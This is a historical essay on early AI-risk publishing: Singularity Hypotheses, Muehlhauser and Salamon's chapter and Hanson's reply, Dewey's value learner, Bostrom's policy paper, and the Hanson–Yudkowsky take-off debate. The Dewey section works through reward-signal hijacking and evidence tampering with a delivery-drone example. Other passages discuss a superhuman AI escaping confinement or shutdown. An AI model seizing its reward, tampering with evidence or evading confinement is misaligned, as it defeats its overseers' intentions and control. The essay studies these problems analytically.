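Part of that plan did reach academic print in 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wrote that a Friendly AI with enough of a head start "could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs". Their chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection from the science publisher Springer, and is followed directly by Robin Hanson's objection to giving anyone that much power. Much of the literature in these years, including an early mathematical design for a machine that learns what to value, appeared in collections, conference proceedings and smaller journals.

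### An open call and 21 replies

Eden, Moor and colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of 20 chapters for scientifically literate non-specialists. Amnon Eden was a computer scientist at the University of Essex, and his three co-editors were philosophers. Springer dated the book 2012, but the hardback came out in April 2013.

The editors, Eden, Søraker and Moor, advertised for contributions in *The Singularity Hypothesis*. They asked for abstracts by January 2011 and essays of about 7,000 words by that September, and promised a peer-reviewed volume. Someone reposted the call on LessWrong, where one reader predicted in *Singularity nonfiction compilation to be written* that well-known people would get the places, "probably with a heavy bias toward academics". The editors evidently did not rely on the open call alone, as they later wrote in *About the Volume* that they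 had invited "prominent thinkers". But staff of the Singularity Institute, which was not a university, wrote three of the 20 chapters.

Muehlhauser used *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* to invite comments from LessWrong readers while the chapter was under review. In the printed version, he and Salamon thank anonymous reviewers as well as Bostrom, Chalmers, Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It is unclear how many referees reviewed each chapter of the 2012 book. *Call for contributions* (2013) promised that at least one editor and one specialist would review each submission to a planned second volume, but the call for the 2012 book had no such rule.

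The editors printed 21 short replies, covering every chapter except their own overview and two others. Hanson's reply, for example, takes up two pages after a chapter of 26. The editors often chose someone who disagreed with the chapter. Vernor Vinge answered three of the sceptical chapters, the futurist Ray Kurzweil answered one that attacked his forecasts, and the sceptic Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors answered Jürgen Schmidhuber. Chalmers had been able to answer his critics in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, but the chapter authors here got no space to respond.

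Six chapters make up a part of the book called "Skepticism". Eden and colleagues summarise them in their overview:

- Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman reported on a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research. The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of machines.
- Theodore Modis, a futurist, argued that technologies follow S-shaped curves, which look exponential only for a while and then level off.
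- Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued that the pace of change is already slowing.
- Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher, described belief in the singularity as a kind of millenarian ideology.
- Bringsjord and his co-authors compared it to fideism, religious faith that treats evidence as irrelevant.
- Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist, accepted that change is accelerating but saw no reason why the next leap should matter more than earlier ones.

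In a review that the editors reprinted on their blog *Singularity Hypotheses*, the sociologist Ted Goertzel complained that many of the sceptics "demolish straw men" by attacking Kurzweil's popular book instead of the more careful chapters in the same volume as theirs. His son Ben had co-written one of those chapters, so he was not a neutral judge, but he had a point. Muehlhauser and Salamon said that they did not assume exponential progress, so Modis's curves do not refute their argument. Another reviewer, the technology executive David Wood, found the contributors "speaking right past each other".

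### Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion* that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if people build it, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. They also argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would do enormous good. They defined intelligence as an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. By "AI" they meant a machine at least as capable as people in virtually every domain of interest. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson did not qualify, because it would be helpless outside its narrow domain.

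They began by admitting that nobody knows how to forecast AI. Experts do little better than lay people, and faster hardware does not guarantee the right software. As a starting point, they imagined a coin tossed once a year to decide whether AI arrives. AI had not arrived in the 56 years since a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956. The table adds what coins with different odds would imply for the rest of the century.

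| Chance of AI each year | Chance of no AI in 56 years | Chance of AI between 2012 and 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.3 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 57 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 95 per cent | 8 per cent |

The long wait is strong evidence against the 10 per cent coin, but it barely helps in choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which imply very different chances of AI by 2100. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore considered what might change the pace of progress. It could slow if hardware stopped improving, the easy discoveries ran out, society collapsed, or people decided not to build AI. It could speed up through larger datasets, a race to be first, or better algorithms. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at world-champion level, and six years later the program Deep Junior needed a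 hundredth of that.

They concluded that nobody should be 90 per cent confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They conceded that this was "not scientific", although the editors had asked contributors for a falsifiable conjecture. Their caution about dates still looks sound, but they judged methods less well. They gave most attention to Hutter's AIXI and Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, and were impressed that a simplified AIXI had learned to play Pac-Man. They gave one paragraph to large datasets, which they credited with recent gains in translation and speech recognition, and which turned out to matter far more.

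Their argument that superhuman AI would follow begins with the advantages of being software, rather than with Chalmers's proportionality thesis. A machine can fill a warehouse because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull, as a brain does. Signals in nerves travel at no more than about 75 metres a second. People have to teach each new worker, but a company can copy a trained AI. If one AI becomes 10 per cent better at earning money from rented hardware, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it. Such machines would also have the motive for self-improvement that Omohundro and Bostrom had described.

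A footnote based on work by Hanson gives a reason why the change might be sudden. Suppose machines do their share of AI research almost instantly and people do the rest at the usual speed. When the machines' share rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the human part shrinks from 50 units to 49, and research speeds up by only 2 per cent. When it rises from 98 to 99 per cent, the human part halves and research runs twice as fast. At 100 per cent, people no longer slow it down.

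These advantages make it likely that machines that matched people would soon overtake them in many kinds of work, but they do not show how far the machines would get. The need for experiments and shortages of computing power could still slow research after people had stopped doing it. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed the exhaustion of easy discoveries as a possible obstacle to human-level AI, but did not mention it again when they described what would happen afterwards.

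They argued that people risked ending up like apes watching humans take over the planet, with nothing to bargain with. The machines would keep their original goals, and unless those goals protected what people value, the machines might destroy it as a side effect. They called human extinction the "default outcome". That phrase is stronger than their argument, which relies on Bostrom's account of useful means and so is subject to his exceptions. The argument also relies on the claim that designers would fail to give the machines suitable goals because human values are so complicated.

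They doubted that confinement, deterrents or automatic shutdown devices would hold a superhuman mind. They also warned that other teams might soon build machines with weaker safeguards. A later critic found that the journal papers on confinement had left this point out. They mainly recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means speeding up work that makes AI safe relative to work that makes it powerful.

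### Hanson's answer

Hanson did not dispute their forecast but replied that it was mostly irrelevant, because the conflict they feared is an old one between generations. Human power has grown at an increasing rate, and values change faster when power grows faster. People who live through more change are therefore more likely to live alongside powerful descendants whose values they dislike. In his view, it matters little whether these descendants are machines.

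Hanson compared Muehlhauser and Salamon to political totalitarians, who give up economic growth to keep control of society. "Value totalitarians" would hold back progress until they were sure they could control what their successors want. For this to work, either every team building AI would have to accept the approved values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. He doubted that this was feasible and feared the concentration of power it required, but he conceded that it deserved consideration.

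Someone reposted his reply years later, and readers answered it in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on 'Intelligence Explosion'*. One pointed out that people can call a computer virus their descendant without owing it the tolerance they owe their children, so Hanson needed to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. Another noted that younger generations do not usually have both the power and the willingness to exterminate their elders. These are good objections to his analogy. A further complaint was that he had wrongly accused Muehlhauser and Salamon of distrusting even copied human brains. This complaint is mistaken, because their chapter lists such copies among the systems that might have no clear place for a designer to specify goals.

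Hanson's worry about power still applies. A machine able to prevent every unsafe AI could also prevent many other things, and Muehlhauser and Salamon did not discuss who would decide what it allowed.

### An agent that learns what to value

In another chapter of the book, Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, expected human-level AI to come from combining deep learning, which uses many-layered networks, with reinforcement learning. He argued that a machine built to pursue reward would inevitably become an adversary of people. Dewey (2011) had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Learning what to value* and proposed a different kind of agent.

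Daniel Dewey presented his paper at the fourth conference on artificial general intelligence, in Mountain View, California. These conferences served a small community of researchers who wanted to build machines with general, human-level intelligence. Omohundro had spoken at the 2008 conference. In 2011 the organisers accepted 54 of 103 submissions after refereeing, a much higher proportion than the large machine-learning conferences accept. Dewey's paper is six pages long and has only eight references, including Good's 1965 article and Yudkowsky's chapter.

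Dewey began with an idealised agent that considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward:

value of an action = Σ P(F) × R(F)

Here F is a possible future, P(F) is its probability if the agent takes the action, R(F) is the total reward the agent receives in it, and Σ means the sum over all futures. The formula counts only the reward signal, so if the agent can seize control of that signal, it has a strong reason to do so, whatever behavior the designers hoped to encourage.

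His alternative, the value learner, is uncertain which goal is the right one. It has a set of utility functions, each of which is a rule that scores futures, and it treats what it observes as evidence about them:

value of an action = Σ P(F) × [Σ P(U given F) × U(F)]

The inner sum runs over the utility functions. U(F) is the score function U gives to future F, and P(U given F) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything the agent would have seen by the end of that future.

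*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich without knowing whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 per cent probability to the customer being at home. One utility function gives a score of 1 for delivery to the home, the other gives 1 for delivery to the workplace, and asking the customer first reduces the value by a tenth because of the delay.

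| Action | Score if the customer is at home (60 per cent) | Score if the customer is at work (40 per cent) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the home | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fly to the workplace | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then fly to the right place | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The drone asks first. It gathers information because it wants to serve the right goal, and nobody has to reward it for asking.

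A drone built on the first formula might get one point whenever the customer presses a button to confirm delivery. If the drone can trigger the button itself, doing so a thousand times earns 1,000 points, while a real delivery earns one. The value learner gains nothing from false presses because they bring no sandwich to either address, so both utility functions give that future a score of zero.

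The weak point is P(U given F). *Learning What to Value* claims that such agents can learn any utility function, but only if their designers tell them what to treat as evidence for it. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may have a reason to tamper with the evidence. Suppose a sandwich delivered to the workplace arrives cold and scores only 0.5. If finding out where the customer is doesn't lower the score, a drone that leaves the evidence alone can expect 0.8 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). But if its rule treats the location of the customer's phone as conclusive, and it can make the phone report "home", it can fly to the home and expect a score of 1, even when the customer is at work.

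Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) later worked out when agents have such an incentive, and described an "indifferent" agent that does not. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (2016) went back to reward signals, but treated them as evidence about the utility function and constrained the agent's actions to remove the incentive to tamper with the signal. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* listed open problems in learning values from labelled examples. Dewey had replaced the problem of writing down human values with the problem of specifying what counts as evidence for them. This is progress, because people can often recognise a good outcome they could not have described in advance, but it is not yet a solution.

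Dewey's objection to reinforcement learning holds by definition for the idealised agents in his paper. It has to be tested experimentally for language models trained by that method, and the results for OpenAI's o3 and the open model Olmo 3 differ.

According to Hibbard, Dewey's paper was one of three at the 2011 conference that used the mathematics of rational agents to study unwanted behaviour. Hibbard had quarrelled with Yudkowsky over smiling faces in 2006 and was now writing papers on the same problems himself. Muehlhauser and a colleague also relied on Dewey in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, their chapter of the Springer book. They explained that the advanced AI they had in mind would value states of the world, unlike a reward-seeking agent that might hijack its own reward.

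### Conferences and journals of philosophy

The Singularity Institute and its allies tried to reach philosophers. In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Shulman encouraged LessWrong readers to submit work to the singularity track of a European conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. He wrote that good papers could "help to legitimate and cultivate the field", that poor ones might do the reverse, and that the institute might pay for travel.

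The 2011 conference in Thessaloniki, whose invited papers went to *Minds and Machines*, also produced a companion book. Müller collected 30 papers in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in August 2012 with a 2013 copyright date. According to the conference website, PT-AI, the papers passed "two review stages" and the book is downloaded about 15,000 times a year. Bostrom sat on the programme committee and an Oxford programme on future technology was a sponsor, so advocates of the subject had some influence on the event.

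The contents list for *1st PT-AI 2011* on dblp, a computer science bibliography, shows one paper by Stuart Armstrong on oracle AI, two by Roman Yampolskiy, and one by Anders Sandberg on whether engineers could copy a brain. Most of the other papers concern older questions, such as whether computers can understand language or need bodies. A reader who wanted those papers would also come across the argument about risk, but would have been less likely to open a volume devoted to the singularity.

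In one of his papers, Yampolskiy argued that trying to build machines that make ethical decisions was a mistake, and called for a science of "safety engineering" instead. He challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. In the other, he reviewed proposed answers to what he called the singularity paradox, the fear that superintelligent machines will be too stupid to have common sense. Hibbard had mocked the same apparent contradiction in 2006.

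Yampolskiy developed the call for safety engineering with Joshua Fox in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), published in the peer-reviewed philosophy journal *Topoi*. They rejected plans to control AI by constraining its behaviour, and proposed that engineers build machines to maximise what people value and prove that these values would survive self-improvement. They did not supply such a proof, and even a correct one would cover only the values the engineers had specified, so Dewey's problem of learning the right values would remain. The proposal was closer to Yudkowsky's views than Yampolskiy's work on confinement had been. Publishing in *Topoi* also put the argument before philosophers who already wrote about machine ethics, most of whom had less powerful machines in mind.

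### Existential risk in a policy journal

Bostrom wrote for another audience in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), published in *Global Policy*, a peer-reviewed journal whose readers included officials and scholars of international politics. AI is one of several dangers in the article. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Besides extinction, the definition covers a civilisation that stagnates for ever and one that reaches technological maturity but uses it badly, as could happen if machines with worthless goals took control.

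Bostrom's main argument is about the number of future lives at stake. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸), a change far too small to measure, would then save an expected hundred million lives. He also gave much larger estimates for a future in which people settle space or live as software.

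This argument gave advocates a reason to work on AI risk even if they thought a catastrophe unlikely. It treats the loss of people who would never exist as comparable to the deaths of people who do, which many philosophers reject. It also assumes that we know which actions help. Suppose a policy has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by as much. The expected benefit is two million lives, compared with a hundred million if the policy were certain to lower the risk. If the percentages are reversed, there is an expected loss of two million lives. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI policy that precisely, so the scale of the future is a good reason to study the risk, but governments cannot use it to decide which policies to adopt.

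### The absence of machine learning

The researchers best placed to judge how AI might develop went to other conferences. The two largest in machine learning were NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Muehlhauser and Salamon had good reason to cite support from either, but their long list of references includes no paper from them. The closest is a paper on agents that seek knowledge, which Laurent Orseau presented at the 2011 conference on algorithmic learning theory, a smaller and more mathematical meeting. This suggests that there was very little else, though one list of references cannot prove that there was nothing.

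The wider AI research community took some part. Horvitz and Selman's panel had examined long-term risks for AAAI, and AAAI and other computing societies lent their names to the Thessaloniki conference. Terry Winograd, a well-known computer scientist at Stanford, recommended *Singularity Hypotheses* but found its arguments less interesting than the fact that so many serious people cared about the topic.

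There is no sign that the machine-learning conferences rejected such papers, and the authors may seldom have submitted any. A typical paper at these conferences reported an experiment or proved a theorem about a method that people could run. Dewey's agent has to consider every possible future, which no computer can do, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter contains no new experiment. The work therefore went mostly to referees who knew philosophy or the theory of ideal agents, few of whom trained neural networks. Armstrong's paper on value learning reached AI researchers in January 2015, at an ethics workshop attached to AAAI's annual conference.

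## What publication changed and what it left out

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and published two long works of its own that year. The table lists them alongside the main academic texts.

| Year | Text | Review before printing | Authors' affiliation | Sceptics printed alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Comments from the editors and colleagues | Singularity Institute | None, though Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard |
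| 2010 | Chalmers, *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Peer review | Australian National University | About ten of the 26 commentators, in 2012 |
| 2011 | Dewey, conference on artificial general intelligence | Conference referees | Singularity Institute | None |
| 2012 | Bostrom, *Minds and Machines* | Invitation, then three referees | Oxford | Dreyfus, in the same issue |
| 2012 | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Minds and Machines* | Peer review | Oxford | None |
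| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* | Anonymous reviewers | Singularity Institute | Hanson's reply and six sceptical chapters |
| 2013 | Hanson and Yudkowsky, a blog debate from 2008 reissued as a book | Readers' comments on the blog | George Mason University and MIRI | Hanson wrote about half of it |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky, technical report | Published by MIRI itself | MIRI | None |

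Publications seldom combined strict refereeing with open disagreement. The oracle paper passed peer review but appeared without a critic's reply. Springer's editors printed a reply to nearly every chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, but they probably refereed the chapters less strictly. Referees can make an author fix an argument before publication, and printed replies show readers where informed people still disagree.

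Only Chalmers had no formal tie to either the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, but he was also a research associate at Oxford.

### A small circle

All three main journal articles thank staff of the Singularity Institute, and two thank Carl Shulman. Both of the institute's book chapters thank Bostrom. Hanson helped with Yudkowsky's chapter and the oracle paper, then published criticism of Chalmers and of Muehlhauser and Salamon.

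There is nothing improper in this, since authors in a new field have few people to ask, but an assumption that everyone in the circle shared could pass through several outlets unchallenged. Karnofsky found an example in 2012. Muehlhauser and Salamon had discussed question-answering machines very briefly and referred readers to the oracle paper. That paper assumed that such a machine would be an agent with goals, which was the claim Karnofsky wanted to see argued. People had also sent him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, but it builds goals into its definition of AI instead of arguing for them.

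Some references were to sources outside the reviewed literature. Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's 1996 web page about accelerating progress, and both he and the three Oxford authors cited the page about two conversations in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI. In the Oxford volume, a footnote by Yudkowsky sent readers to a web page by Hibbard. These citations fairly credited ideas that had first appeared online, but they also put anecdotes in the same list as refereed research, and a reader had to follow the link to tell them apart.

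### Whether journals were worth the trouble

In March 2011, six months before the institute hired him, Muehlhauser argued for academic publishing in a blog post, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He complained that after ten years the institute had nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. Donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, he wrote, and journal articles would make the institute's views look less "cult-like". Short, well-referenced papers would also save its staff from repeatedly explaining why nobody should just program an AI to maximise happiness. He added that publishing might bring help from able researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky, and that some of the criticism it drew would be right.

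Muehlhauser used a paper that Yudkowsky had put on the web in 2004 to show how a text would have to change before a mainstream journal would take it. The paper proposed that an AI should be guided by people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky explained "volition" with the example of someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In his sense, the person wants box B. Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had a large literature on informed desires like this. He also found two different ideas under the word "extrapolation". One is to tell the person where the diamond is, which changes only the choice of box. The other is to imagine how the person would have turned out after a different upbringing, and that person may not care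 for diamonds. The distinction matters for more than academic style, because an AI that acted on the second idea could give people something they don't now want at all.

Yudkowsky was unenthusiastic about publishing in philosophy journals. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, he suggested that anyone who did so would then have to write a separate essay for people who actually wanted to understand the ideas. "Philosophers are not the actual audience," he wrote. He wanted to reach the general public and competent researchers on general AI, and he feared creating a field in which people earned prestige with papers that were hard to read. He had tried to read one of the main papers on informed desire and given up after a couple of pages. But he agreed that his own 2004 paper needed rewriting. Muehlhauser answered that the AI researchers he had in mind read journals such as *Minds and Machines*,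 which published both Oxford papers the following year.

By then Muehlhauser had already changed his mind once. In April 2011 he argued against publishing in journals, saying that web articles seemed to have had more attention and effect than the print versions, that journal articles took a lot of time and money, and that reviewers disliked novelty. He thought it was easier to influence academics who already knew how to publish, as Shulman had been doing. Readers objected that referees improve papers and stop authors from misdescribing their opponents. One participant noted that Shulman's name had usually appeared in the acknowledgements, so some of the thanks in the journal articles probably reflect this strategy.

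Karnofsky entered the dispute taking the subject seriously. In a June 2010 post on the charity evaluator's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, though he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors. Two years later he complained that it had produced an enormous amount of argument without clearly answering his basic objections. Its staff published little for their number and spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He also thought its supporters were too ready to blame poor reasoning in the people they failed to persuade.

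More papers alone would not have satisfied Karnofsky. He called "publish more papers" a very vague goal and asked for tests that the institute could fail, such as winning support from impressive people who were not already drawn to it, or making something that customers would buy. A paper in a sympathetic collection is a weak test by this standard. In the discussion under his post, one critic said the institute's papers defended such obvious points that he had tended to class them as outreach. The critic still saw value in them, because journalists and conference organisers look for published experts.

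Muehlhauser replied that the two institutes complemented each other. Oxford supplied peer-reviewed papers and a university's credibility, while his own staff were free to do research that academics would find strange. He added that Bostrom's forthcoming book would cover very little of what the two groups had worked out in conversation. He thus answered the charge of idleness but also conceded Karnofsky's complaint, since outsiders could not assess arguments that existed only in conversation. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that in October Yudkowsky still had to write up a list of unsolved problems about Friendly AI and was thinking of posting the first draft on Facebook.

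### The debate on the blog

Yudkowsky's plan in the Oxford volume depended on one AI project suddenly becoming far more capable than all the others. Chalmers's premises don't settle whether this would happen, because many projects could reach superintelligence at the same time. The most thorough discussion of the question took place on Hanson's blog in late 2008.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which invests in a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

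Hanson then described a real team that had come close to trying it. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and he asked why a small group of AI minds should do better.

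Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's team could improve its software but not its members' brains, whereas an AI might improve its own mind. This difference weakens the comparison, but it does not answer Hanson's point about small insights, because an AI might also need many of them and have to get some from other people's work.

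Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a leader gets ahead, including information leaks and shared standards. To see why leaks matter, suppose a project improves its AI by 10 per cent a month and its rivals copy everything three months later. The project stays 33 per cent ahead. If nothing leaks and the rivals improve by 5 per cent a month on their own, after two years the project is three times as far along as they are. But leaks limit the lead much less if progress is very fast. At 50 per cent a month, a project is more than three times ahead of rivals who copy it three months later. Hanson expected leaks to keep competitors close, but Yudkowsky expected AI to improve too fast for leaks to do this.

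Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint 55 posts from the debate, 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests. No journal gave an opponent so much room. The debaters could also clear up misunderstandings during a discussion. When Hanson used "unfriendly" of a competitor that dominates the others, Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for an AI's goals and behaviour, and Hanson reworded the sentence. But when Hanson wrote that he was not sure he understood "recursivity", there was no editor to insist on an exact definition.

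### Yudkowsky's report on returns

In April 2013, MIRI issued a 93-page report on an open problem in its research, according to its *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013). The problem was Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which his commentators had mostly passed over. In the report, Yudkowsky asked how large the returns would be if an AI used its improvements to improve itself further.

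He returned to Fermi's atomic pile and added a detail relevant to a weakness of the 2008 analogy, which had left out how long each round of fission takes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in the pile came out late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without them, each fission would have led to only 0.9946 more, and the reaction would have died away. With them, the figure was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi's team let the pile run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, which would have taken the faster reaction 1.4 seconds. Building a chip factory slows AI research as the late neutrons slowed the pile, so an intelligence explosion is sudden only if the machine can make most of its improvements without such delays.

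Yudkowsky compared three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that reinvestment hardly matters. If the gain is the logarithm of the work, for example, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3 units. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the gain only to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributed to Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until its doubling time is between a month and a year, but no single machine matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", one machine finds improvements it can make quickly, and these make it capable enough to invent the technology needed for further improvements.

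He favoured the explosion, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain apparently did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection acting on brains, and the relation between effort and gains may be different for engineers.

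Yudkowsky's best proposal was that people on each side should write down their assumed returns as curves and state which facts about evolution, computer chips or chess programs would prove them wrong. This would have exposed the argument to evidence in a way that none of the journal papers did. But his report mostly explains why someone should do this work. One reader thought a technical writer could turn the report into a journal paper or two in about a week, but an economics referee might well have asked him to supply some of the curves first.

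### What went into *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. One chapter has the same title as his 2012 paper and restates its two theses. His calculations with Shulman about rerunning evolution appear in the chapter on routes to superintelligence. The chapters on control cover confinement and oracles. They also cover tools, which Karnofsky had criticized the Oxford authors for overlooking. Dewey's value learner appears in the chapter on how a machine could acquire values.

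Bostrom also drew on unrefereed work in the book. He discussed Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at length, and he used the story of the AI and the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how a harmless-looking goal could end in disaster. Yudkowsky had given a hopeful answer to that story in 2001.

For the speed of a take-off, Bostrom proposed a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

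The rate of improvement equals optimisation power, the skilled effort going into the improvement, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to it. If an AI's help doubles the effort from 100 units to 200 while recalcitrance stays at 10, the rate doubles from 10 to 20. If recalcitrance also doubles, the rate remains 10. The formula separates the two quantities that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about, but predicting whether there will be an explosion still requires estimating both.

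### Measuring the effect

In 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 167 citations of Bostrom's 2012 paper and 64 of the oracle paper, or about 12 and five a year on average. The totals are not divided by date, so they do not show whether scholars noticed the papers at once or only after Bostrom's book and the later advances in AI. Crossref counts only references that publishers have registered with it, so the totals leave out most discussion on websites, where much of this literature's audience was.

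A citation may also be weak evidence of influence. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a technical survey, credits Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell with beginning the systematic study of these risks. Its reference for that statement is Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which serves as a respectable source for a claim about other people.

It is easier to show that the early texts reached particular readers. By 2012, as Muehlhauser pointed out to Karnofsky, the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk and discussed both Yudkowsky and Omohundro. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) recommended *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one such risk, without endorsing everything in the book. GiveWell's staff had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks and found most of those they heard unconvincing.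 They also gave weight to an open letter on AI safety research that well-known machine-learning researchers had signed earlier that year. Mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before the letter, they wrote, so three years of refereed papers had evidently not been enough to change that.

It is unclear whether review improved the arguments. Bostrom's paper is more careful than Omohundro's, but he was a trained philosopher, and without the referees' reports nobody can tell which qualifications they asked for. Referees or editors also missed an apparent thousandfold error in his calculation with Shulman. The clearest improvement came after publication, when Chalmers gave his argument from evolution a smaller role in response to a printed commentary. Muehlhauser made an equally useful correction in a blog post by distinguishing two senses of "extrapolation".

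Muehlhauser openly hoped publication would give the ideas standing, which lends some support to the view that this was its main effect. But the standing came slowly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics regarded work on AI alignment as "very fringe". The ideas also attracted researchers without a journal's approval. The same article reports that many leading researchers credit Yudkowsky's online writings, including a long Harry Potter story, with bringing them into the field.

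Other accounts give the early papers a smaller role. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the field's culture to cybernetics and transhumanism, which are much older. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* points out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made dangerous machines familiar, and suggests that recent progress in AI might have led the Pope and the United Nations to speak about the risks anyway. That may well be true of public concern, but it is less convincing for research, because films don't give engineers a problem to work on.

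*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning their philosophical concerns into a technical programme. The 2016 paper set out five problems, including how to prevent harmful side effects and how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. Dewey had already written about cheating of this kind, by a machine that seizes its own reward signal, but the 2016 paper described the problem in terms of systems that machine-learning researchers could build and test.

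A recent map of the field, *A genealogy of AI safety*, gives a rough idea of what else came later by sorting the work of about 115 organisations into 17 research directions. They include value learning, the theory of agents, and AI control, which has something in common with the papers on confinement. Interpretability (studying how a model works internally) and the evaluation of trained models have little counterpart in the texts of 2008 to 2013.

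Sceptics did not produce a comparable literature. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that systematically opposes the case, apart from Müller and Cannon's paper, so it takes most of its opposing arguments from the popular media. Thorstad's article is another exception. The printed replies of 2012 contain good objections, but few of their writers developed them further. This shortage is poor evidence that the advocates were right, since academics who think a subject is fringe seldom spend years refuting it.

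The advocates went on publishing their own work. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes research papers as one of four things that hold the community together, along with forecasting, prize competitions, and online forums with career advice. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine-learning outlets. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.
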